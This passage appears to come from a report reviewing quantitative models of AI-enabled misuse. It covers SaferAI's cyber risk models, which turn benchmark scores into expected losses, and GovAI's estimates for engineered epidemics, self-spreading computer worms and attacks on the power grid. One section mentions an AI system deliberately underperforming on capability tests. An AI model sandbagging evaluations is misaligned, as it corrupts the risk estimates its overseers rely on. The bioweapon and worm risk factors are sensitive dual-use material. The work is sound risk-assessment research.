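| Collection | 75% | 90% | 95% |

If these were the only steps, the best guesses would give the gang a 31.5% chance of success (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9). The low figures for all three steps give about 4%, and the high figures give about 77%. All three best guesses are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but the estimate is already very uncertain before considering AI.

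The researchers also tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. They warned him that some of the values might be false. They raised execution from 50% to 85% and privilege escalation from 70% to 90%, and cut collection from 90% to 25%. He objected to all three false values, but he called the one for privilege escalation only "a little high" and suggested 60% for execution, which is still above the original. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may be drawn towards the numbers in a finished model. A review like this probably catches large errors more reliably than moderate ones.

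The baseline is meant to describe attackers whose AI, if they have any, is too weak to solve even the easiest task used in the next step. To support this, Murray and colleagues point out that in May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the tests they use. But it did solve some, and criminals may already have had some help from AI when the baseline figures were collected. If so, the method would understate how much AI adds.

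### Choosing the tests and questioning the experts

Murray and colleagues reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They looked for ones that resembled real attacks, that other researchers trusted and that the best models hadn't yet mastered, with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most benchmarks failed because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers.

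The researchers chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In BountyBench, an AI system has to detect, exploit or repair real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank 47 detection tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them. Each risk factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. For instance, BountyBench is used for factors that involve exploiting software flaws, and Cybench for those that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools.

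The fifth step links the benchmarks to the attack. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the value of a risk factor if the attackers have full access to an AI and a certain task is the hardest one it can solve. "Hardest" means that the AI solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. The experts are supposed to consider both whether the skills used in that task would be useful and what else such an AI could do.

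For example, an expert imagined an AI that could solve Cybench puzzles only up to the difficulty of one that took the fastest human team 11 minutes. The expert estimated the ransomware gang's chance of moving between machines with that AI's help, then did the same for AIs that could solve harder puzzles. Each expert had 50 such questions to answer, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Each answer included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

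To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This leaves out little, because even a perfect AI could multiply the chance of success at such a step by at most about 1.18.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers online with the help of experienced forecasters, and then answered again. They didn't have to reach a consensus.

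Much of the discussion was about factors that hacking tests don't measure. Some experts argued that the main barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had required applicants to deposit one bitcoin. Other experts thought that newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, particularly in countries where the law is weak. But some pointed out that a gang needs a reputation before victims take its threats seriously.

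The experts also disagreed about how many attacks each gang would attempt. AI could take over the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but a gang might hold back because more attacks would attract more police attention. A higher benchmark score doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the number of attacks depends on the gang's goals and fears.

The benchmarks were more informative about the chance of breaking in. The experts generally agreed that an AI that could do only the easier tasks would hardly help. Some thought that an AI that could do the harder tasks, which involve exploiting real flaws, might bring that chance close to 100%.

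The experts' final estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of gangs has no such limit. The estimates also varied more as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

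### Combining the estimates

The sixth step starts by multiplying the step probabilities, as in the five-step attack described earlier, but each of them now also depends on the AI's test performance:

P(attack) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ means the first step succeeds, s₂ means the second step succeeds, and so on. B is the AI's level on the relevant benchmark, and the vertical bar means "given".

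Some steps involve more than one method, and Murray and colleagues combine these in three ways. If the attacker needs every method to work, they multiply the probabilities (AND). If any one of them is enough and the attacker can try them all, the formula is

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the chances that each of the m methods works by itself. If the attacker can try only one method, for instance because a failed attempt would reveal the attack, they treat the step as a CHOICE.

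Suppose experts estimate that a gang has a 30% chance of tricking an employee and a 40% chance of exploiting a software flaw, and that the two are independent. If the gang needs both, its chance of success is 12%. If either is enough and it can try both, its chance is 58%. If it can try only one, its chance is 30% or 40%. The same two estimates can therefore give results that differ almost fivefold, depending on how the analyst thinks the attack works.

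Models of this kind can include a "leak" term, which adds some probability that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. A small positive value would have allowed for such routes, but someone would still have had to choose it.

The next task is to turn each expert's range into a probability distribution. For probabilities, the researchers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities, they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

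mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the expert's best guess, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, which the researchers adjust to fit the expert's range and stated confidence. If an expert's best guess is 200 gangs and the limits come out at 100 and 900, the mean is 300. A long upper range raises the mean well above the best guess, and this turns out to matter for the results.

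The researchers combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. They pick one expert at random, draw a random value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiply the values to get an expected annual loss. They repeat this many times and look at the spread of the results.

Using one expert's estimates at a time preserves the correlation between them, since an expert who expects a lot from AI tends to give high values throughout. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change nothing. The first expects harm to be multiplied by 16 and the second by 1, which averages to 8.5. If the simulation instead took each factor from either expert at random, the average would be only about 5 (1.5⁴), and most runs would use a combination of estimates that neither expert holds.

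The result is a range of estimates of the average annual loss. It doesn't show how much losses would vary from year to year. If 10% of the draws exceed $1 billion, these experts' views imply a 10% chance that the annual average is above $1 billion. The chance that losses exceed $1 billion in a particular year could be quite different, especially if a few very large attacks cause most of the damage.

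### Nine people and five simulated experts

A single scenario had already taken a great deal of the experts' time, and the full set required thousands of estimates. So for the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, including one who leads teams that test companies by attacking them. They told the model to analyse the benchmark task, set a plausible range, criticise its own reasoning and then give a final estimate. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

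Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the small-business ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%.

These gaps compound, so if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times lower (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and the product of three is about 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the simulated experts' did, both for the AI of the time and for a more capable one. In some cases, the rise was more than ten times larger.

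It's unclear which group's estimates are closer to the truth, and agreement between them wouldn't have shown that either was accurate. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts' totals are too low. But the human average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated draws used to calculate it, so a minority of very high values must have pulled it up. The gap between the two groups' medians is probably smaller.

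The simulated experts have other weaknesses. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told that such an AI could also solve all the easier ones. They disagreed with each other less than the humans did, probably in part because one model played all five experts. In an earlier test, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, so it is unclear how closely they would match the estimates of another nine people.

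The comparison also covers only one scenario, ransomware, which experts know a fair amount about from police investigations, leaks and insurance claims. Close agreement on ransomware probabilities doesn't show that Claude can estimate how a leading state's spies would use AI, and few human experts could check those estimates.

### Seven scenarios up, two down

To estimate the effect of the AI available in late 2025, Murray and colleagues placed real models on their scale of difficulty. The best BountyBench result they had came from OpenAI's o3, which had detected five of the flaws. These flaws ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest, and the ranks add up to 113. Murray and colleagues then added the ranks of the tasks, starting from the easiest, for as long as the total stayed below 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing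 harder.

o3 had actually solved two of those 14 tasks and three harder ones. It had three tries at each task, whereas the experts were asked to assume an AI that succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The researchers call the procedure imperfect and think it probably underestimated the AI of the time, because BountyBench had no results for newer models. The question itself is also a problem, since no real model fits the description the experts had in mind.

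The estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with AI at this level, and considerably higher still with a then-hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The models that broke into Zero Energy a year later are probably much closer to that hypothetical AI, so the 2025 figures for "current" AI are already out of date.

None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The models did not clearly show that AI would let ransomware gangs move up to bigger victims. In the models, more gangs attacked small businesses, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For sabotage, however, the number of attackers rose faster for the large electricity company than for the small one, particularly with the more capable AI.

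The largest increase from the AI of the time was in the amateur's phishing scam. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. This is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests either skill. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable benchmark and assume that ability in one area is some evidence of ability in another. The phishing estimate therefore seems to depend much more on Claude's prior assumptions about AI than on any test score. It is also in some tension with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that phishing didn't surge after the release of ChatGPT.

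The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two explanations, and probably both apply. First, the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Second, they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the mean.

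The PERT formula shows how the second effect works. Suppose the baseline best guess for damage is $1 million, with limits of $100,000 and $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.35 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but sets the limits at $500,000 and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. Estimated harm drops by more than half, although nobody has suggested that AI makes the attack less damaging.

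The fall is therefore probably mostly an artefact. AI tools may well slow an expert down at first, but a leading espionage unit could stop using them if they didn't help, and the simulated experts accepted that such a unit would limit the problem. The narrower ranges also lowered individual factors in some scenarios where the total went up, so those increases may be too small.

### What the dollar figure means

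Murray and colleagues present their figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks or steps to defend against first. Errors that affect every scenario equally would cancel out in a comparison. But the narrow ranges distort the figures most where the baseline is most lopsided, so they could change the order of the scenarios as well as the size of the figures.

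The method maps benchmark performance to expected annual harm, so even accurate estimates wouldn't amount to a forecast. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can run the benchmarks, find the hardest task the model solves reliably, and look up the corresponding loss. The experts don't need to meet again, because they have already given estimates for AI systems that didn't exist when they were asked. Murray and colleagues see this as an advantage over trials with human participants, which can only measure existing models.

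But the mapping has no dates in it. The growth of harm over time depends on several things:

growth in harm per year = (harm added per level of difficulty) × (levels gained per year) + (effect of everything else that changes)

The experts' answers provide only the first term. Suppose the mapping shows that harm doubles when AI moves up one level on a benchmark. If harm keeps doubling at each further level, the same expert estimates are consistent with harm quadrupling every year, with AI moving up a level every six months, or growing by about 41% a year, with each level taking two years.

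These growth rates also assume that every attacker in the scenario starts using the new AI as soon as it exists, that defences don't improve, and that higher profits don't attract more attackers. A forecaster would have to estimate how quickly attackers adopt the AI, how much defences improve and how many new attackers join, and could then check the prediction against recorded losses. Another option is to skip the mapping and ask experts directly what losses they expect.

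Murray and colleagues describe their approach as a mechanism for forecasting risk as AI improves, and the mapping could be one part of a forecast. It would supply H in the formula given earlier for the nine scenarios, but none of the probabilities.

The mapping also ends at the hardest task in each benchmark. It would give the same estimate for a model that can barely solve that task and one that can break into Zero Energy without help, so it can't show how much more harm the stronger model might do.

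## Estimating rare catastrophes: engineered epidemics, computer worms and grid attacks

Ransomware gangs attack often enough for analysts to estimate how frequently they succeed, even if the data are poor. Some of the worst possible misuse has no such record. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic with an engineered virus. McDonnell (2026) reports in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the US has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its power grid, although a senior energy official said the threat is growing.

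A record with no events is weak evidence about the size of a risk. One researcher puts the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15% without a much more capable AI system and at 1.05%, seven times as high, with one. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years is 93% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher rate, so half a century of data would hardly help anyone choose between them.

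To estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, an analyst has to use data on other events, and needs a threat scenario to know which data are relevant. For example, nobody can count epidemics started by lone attackers, so an analyst might instead count biology degrees, failed terrorist plots and deaths in natural epidemics. Forecasters call a set of comparable past events a reference class. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, has published three reports on rare catastrophes, each about one narrow scenario.

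### An epidemic started by one person

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers attacks by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years.

According to GovAI's online summary of the report, if AI enabled an additional 10% of STEM undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, the annual chance of a lone-wolf epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The summary estimates the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths, or $120 billion, a year. The full report gives a larger rise, from 0.15% to about 1%, with 12,000 additional deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion. It's unclear why the two versions differ, although the summary's probabilities match the median answers of the report's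 reviewers.

The estimate depends on two test results. In the first test, STEM graduates in a randomised trial have three months and $100,000 to make the virus. Access to the latest AI raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. (Hong and colleagues' trial was shorter and found no such gain.) In the second test, STEM graduates use AI to write an attack plan, and judges appointed by the US national security community give it an average score of 7 out of 9.

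Righetti turns these results into deaths with six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

He estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. An arrow in the table marks a value that he changes once AI has passed both tests.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
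| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed outside one | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: capable people who would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

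### Numbers for things that have never happened

The evidence is best for the first and last factors. For A, Righetti counted the degrees awarded in the US, estimated how many of their holders could spend at least $10,000, and scaled the result up to the world. For D, he used the death tolls of natural epidemics, but the average still depends heavily on the deadliest ones. Most of the estimates he compared fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4–1.1 million.

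He found only one published numerical estimate of L, in which experts gave novices a 0% to 5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55% to 75%. He also used a forecasting survey, and checked both against error rates in other technical work, such as surgery. To judge how long an attacker would keep trying, he looked at past terrorist plots and, as a rough check, at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. The survey results implied that most STEM graduates who could succeed today would need at least a year, so AI would have to help people who otherwise give up after three to six months.

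For O, the closest reference class is a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded (21%). Righetti set rough limits using two other reference classes. Of 32 plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured or killed the target, and of 23 major heists, 18 succeeded. None of these is very similar to releasing a virus, but together they make it hard to defend a figure close to 0% or 100%.

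He then argued that O should be higher for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, because they are probably unusually capable. One passage in the report raises it to 50% for novices, while the detailed table has 26%. Using 50% for both groups without PhDs would raise the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from about 1.1% to about 2%. (The report's summary tables also label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

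R is the most uncertain factor. Righetti judged that about two people with STEM degrees in the past 30 years might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents give a rate about ten times higher. Public records may miss most attempts. They list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the US this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. His range for STEM graduates spans a factor of 100, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million.

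E is the product of three guesses: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. That comes to 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He leaves out most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so readers can't check E the way they can check the other factors.

### How much of the increase comes from the trial

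Multiplying the values in the table gives an annual chance of about 0.16% without the AI system and 1.1% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulations. But the laboratory trial measures only one of the values that change, L for STEM graduates. Changing that value alone raises the chance to about 0.47%.

The trial therefore accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgements that such an AI would also double the success rate of PhDs, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without PhDs twice as likely to try. These judgements are plausible; for example, people who expect to succeed are probably more willing to try. But even a perfectly run trial would give a developer no evidence about most of the added risk.

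The attack-plan test doesn't change any value because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets a drop in the average ability of those who manage to make a virus. At present, a graduate who manages this is probably exceptional, and so more likely to succeed at the rest of the attack. With AI, less exceptional people would also get that far.

The death estimates need a separate check because they don't match the full report's assumption of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The online summary's figures imply 2 million (10,000 deaths divided by a 0.5-point rise in probability, or 10,000 / 0.005), while the full report's own results imply only about 1.3 million (12,000 / 0.009).

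The main reason is probably that the report gives medians of its simulated annual death tolls (2,000 without the AI system and 14,000 with it), whereas 2.5 million is an average pulled up by the deadliest epidemics. If the simulated tolls are roughly log-normal (a distribution with a long upper tail), the published ranges imply an average about four times the median. Expected deaths in the AI scenario would then be closer to 60,000 a year than 14,000. The average is the better figure for weighing the cost of safeguards because it fully counts the worst outcomes.

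The dollar figure also depends on the value assigned to each death. Righetti uses $8.75 million, following US government practice, but accepts that a lower value would be defensible for a global estimate. At $3 million, one of the alternatives he lists, 12,000 deaths would come to $36 billion a year instead of roughly $100 billion.

### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are fairly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had already read a draft of his reasoning, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them.

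The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On some factors, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought the opposite. One reviewer didn't expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all. The median specialist thought AI would raise the number of people capable of making a virus to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000.

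Some reviewers considered raising R in the AI scenario but decided this would be too speculative. Leaving R unchanged in the table lowers the chance of an epidemic from 1.1% to about 0.7%, so this one judgement could explain much of the gap between Righetti and the reviewers.

Righetti says his estimate may be best seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI at this level, because it leaves out states and larger groups. The estimate assumes that developers add no new safeguards. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses, the estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year.

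### Computer worms and their one hard step

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. There have been many worms, but few very costly ones. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both were 2017 worms that damaged data. Because there are so few such cases, Halstead and Righetti rely more on the details of each attack than on the number of attacks.

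Both worms used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tools in April 2017, and both worms appeared within two months. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment. The worms came soon after the most difficult part became available to anyone, which suggests that this part had been the bottleneck.

They call that part an "elite exploit". It takes control of a machine remotely, with administrator rights and without the victim doing anything, and works on software that runs on more than 10 million systems. The surveyed experts broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the rest of the work.

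However, the 2017 leak doesn't show that a single hacker could do that other work, because Russia was behind NotPetya, and a state already has people who can build and release a worm. From 1998 to 2005, individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but defences were much weaker then. This is better evidence that some hackers are willing to release worms than that they could do so today.

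Halstead and Righetti's model keeps capability, willingness and damage separate. It covers five levels of attacker, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states. In the AI scenario, a study finds that access to the best AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, the scenario also assumes that developers release such models for anyone to download, without safeguards.

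The survey behind the report suggests that there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professional hackers. If these are the moderately skilled hackers in the scenario, 2,500 to 25,000 of them could develop an elite exploit. The number of attacks would then depend on how many of those were willing to release a worm, which the study wouldn't measure. If one in 10,000 of them did so each year, there would be one attack every four years at the low end and two or three a year at the high end.

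To estimate damage, Halstead and Righetti also considered how the two attacks could have gone differently. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. They think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. This method makes better use of two events than averaging their costs would, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about which changes were realistic.

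### A survey of about twenty people

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents read an earlier version of the report and considered two cases, one in which AI stopped improving and one in which it reached the level in the scenario. They estimated the parts of the risk model and also estimated the total risk directly, in case the model was wrong.

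In the model, AI increased expected damage from the first major worm of the year by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. In the direct estimates, the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

The direct estimates depend less on a stipulated attack path, because respondents could include routes that the model leaves out. But the questions still fixed the type of attack and what AI had made possible. The same small group also answered both kinds of question, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

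The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but disagreed about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Two people can reach similar totals if one assumes many capable hackers with little interest in worms and the other assumes a few determined ones, but they would probably recommend different defences.

The tripling also applies only if the capability is widely available. If a forecaster in 2025 thought there was a 10% chance of that happening in time to affect 2026, their estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm would be only 1.2 times as high (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2). In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029.

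Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic developed Claude Mythos after the survey and it is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. They don't think their condition has been met, since no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an openly released version would meet it. They advise treating all their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

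The model also leaves out worms that can change their own code after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a prototype worm that uses AI to reason as it spreads and takes over computing power from the machines it infects. They built it in an isolated virtual environment, according to *Scientific American*. If such worms can get into systems without an elite exploit, a test for elite exploits would miss them.

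### Working backwards from a blackout

An analyst can also start from the harm and ask what would have to happen to cause it. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from $100 billion of economic damage and estimates that an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week.

That is 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. The disruption is roughly 10,000 times that of the largest recorded cyberattack on a grid, which implies that the recorded attack caused around 70,000 person-days without power. This comparison shows how far an attacker would have to exceed past attacks, but it doesn't give the probability of that happening.

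A hypothetical scenario can produce a frightening damage estimate without showing how hard the attack would be or who could carry it out. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the grid that serves the eastern two-thirds of the US. According to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report puts the damage at about $500 billion.

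GovAI examined two ways of causing the week-long blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a blackout that spreads through the grid and then stop operators from restoring power. In both cases, attackers are limited by their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by a single narrow technical bottleneck like the elite exploit.

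In an invented example, an attack requires success at 50 sites, and the attempts are independent. If the attackers succeed 90% of the time at each site, the whole attack has about a 0.5% chance of success. At 99%, it has about a 61% chance. A test of ten attempts can't reliably distinguish these two success rates, because a system that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all ten about 35% of the time.

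Real sites wouldn't be independent, since some share equipment and a failure at one might alert the others. The attackers would also need enough people and preparation to run all the operations together, and breaking into one simulated network tests very little of this. A low score is also inconclusive, because the inability argument depends on there being a single hard step that the model fails.

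GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause this much damage to the grid would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. Leading states may already be able to cause such damage, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

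Attacks causing $10 billion of damage appear qualitatively easier, and GovAI suggests that they may give developers more useful thresholds. At the same cost per person-day, such an attack would cut off power to 10 million people for a week, though the cost per person might be quite different in a smaller blackout. It would still be about a thousand times as large as the largest recorded attack.

### Where each report puts its condition

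| Report | Starts from | Estimates | What one test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Two test results | Chance of an epidemic and deaths per year | The value of one factor for one group |
| Worms | A capability that many hackers have gained | Chance and cost of a major worm | Whether AI removes the main bottleneck |
| Power grid | $100 billion of damage | The disruption and attack required | Very little |

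The condition is easiest to check when it is a test result. A developer who ran Righetti's two tests would know whether the AI system had met the condition and could look up the estimated risk. SaferAI's mapping from benchmarks to losses is similar, but the laboratory trial directly measures people's success at a large part of the attack.

Halstead and Righetti also define their condition by the result of a study, but the study would require moderately skilled hackers to spend three months full-time trying to develop some of the most powerful exploits. Without that study, people have to judge from other tests whether the condition holds, as the researchers did with Mythos. An official could accept every number in their model and still not know whether to use the baseline or the AI scenario.

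Working backwards from an outcome avoids this problem, because the disruption needed to cause $100 billion of damage doesn't depend on what AI can do. But a risk estimate also requires the chance that someone can and will carry out the attack, and for the power grid there is no suitable record or single test from which to estimate that chance.

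## How scenario assumptions change the risk figure

Ordinary cybercrime is much better documented than attacks on power grids, but estimates of its harm still depend heavily on what the analyst assumes about attackers and defenders. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each attack four companies a year without using AI. They succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so expected harm is $40 million a year.

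A developer then releases an AI system that does well on a hacking test. An analyst estimates that if every attacker had full access to it, the number of groups would rise to 300, each would attack six companies a year, and 8% of attacks would succeed. The table compares this estimate with two others.

| Assumption | Calculation | Expected harm per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 200 × 4 × 5% × $1 million | $40 million | 1 |
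| Full access | 300 × 6 × 8% × $1 million | $144 million | 3.6 |
| One actor in eight has effective access | $40 million + ⅛ × $104 million | $53 million | 1.3 |
| Full access, but defenders halve the success rate | 300 × 6 × 4% × $1 million | $72 million | 1.8 |

The test score is the same in the last three rows, but the harm that AI adds ranges from $13 million to $104 million.

The two lower figures depend on further assumptions. The $53 million figure is based on the assumption that added harm rises in proportion to the share of actors with access, which is reasonable if those actors are typical. If they were the most active groups and caused half of all harm, the total would be $92 million.

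The $72 million figure includes the effects of both AI and better defences, while the baseline includes neither. If companies would have improved their defences anyway, harm without AI would have halved to $20 million, and AI would still multiply it by 3.6. With those defences and only one actor in eight using AI, harm would be $26.5 million a year. That is less than before the release, even though AI would be adding $6.5 million a year.

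### How errors compound

Suppose that the analyst's estimate of each factor could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, so that the true number of groups could be anywhere from 100 to 900. If the four errors are independent, some of them will probably cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the factors becomes adding, and independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

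combined error = √(4 × (ln 3)²) = 2 × ln 3 = ln 9

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 9, so the $144 million estimate could be anywhere from $16 million to $1.3 billion. If the errors are fully correlated, the factor rises to 81 (3⁴), and the range is about $1.8 million to $11.7 billion.

One mistake can cause errors in several factors at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of a test that understates what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system underperformed on purpose. Every factor that experts estimated from that test would then be too low, in every scenario that used it. Murray and colleagues expect a risk model that included this possibility to be more sensitive to it than to anything else.

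Even a perfect hacking test would narrow the range only slightly. If it measured the success rate exactly and the other three factors kept their independent errors, the estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power √3) in either direction, ranging from $21 million to $970 million. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in their own results.

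Comparisons between rows avoid some of this uncertainty. If each success costs $3 million instead of $1 million, harm triples in every row, but harm with full access is still 3.6 times the baseline. That ratio may be enough for setting priorities, but deciding whether a $50 million safeguard is worth the money requires the dollar figure.

### Dividing the increase among the factors

An analyst may also want to know which factor causes most of the increase, for instance to decide what to defend against. Changing the factors one at a time doesn't answer this. From the baseline, the extra groups alone would add $20 million, the extra attempts $20 million and the higher success rate $24 million. These add up to $64 million, but the actual increase is $104 million because each change makes the others more harmful. The amount each factor adds therefore depends on the order of the changes, and the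 extra groups add $48 million if they come last.

Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln 3.6 = ln 1.5 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.6 + ln 1

The terms stand for the groups, the attempts, the success rate and the damage, in that order. The first two are each about 0.405, so the groups and the attempts each account for about 32% of the increase. The third is about 0.470, so the success rate accounts for about 37%. The fourth is 0, so the damage accounts for none of it.

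Murray and colleagues use this method for their nine scenarios. They describe it in terms of Shapley values from game theory, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. For a simple product on a logarithmic scale, every order gives the same answer. A factor that falls gets a negative share, and the shares add up to 100% when the minus signs are ignored.

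These shares also depend on the scenario. If defenders halve the success rate from 8% to 4%, it falls below the 5% baseline. The shares for groups and attempts are then about 39% each, and the share for the success rate is −22%. The success rate contributed most under full access without a response from defenders, but now it reduces harm, although the AI system and its test score haven't changed. A company that relied on the earlier shares might spend its money on blocking break-ins when the remaining growth came from the number of attacks.

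### What SaferAI's models leave out

SaferAI's risk models contain several simplifications. Murray and colleagues state the direction of the resulting error only for extreme losses. The other directions in the table are inferences from how each factor enters the calculation.

| Simplification | Estimated harm with AI is probably | What could weaken or reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker has unrestricted access | Too high | Safeguards may rarely stop determined attackers |
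| Defenders don't respond to AI | Too high | Attackers may adopt AI much faster than defenders |
| A higher success rate doesn't attract more attackers | Too low | Newcomers may be less skilled and fail more often |
| No attack succeeds by an unlisted route | Too low | Records used for the baseline may already include such attacks |
| Extreme losses have no separate estimate | Too low | Some victims, such as small firms, can lose only so much |
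| Each required step either succeeds or fails | Unclear | Partial success can help or hinder the attacker |

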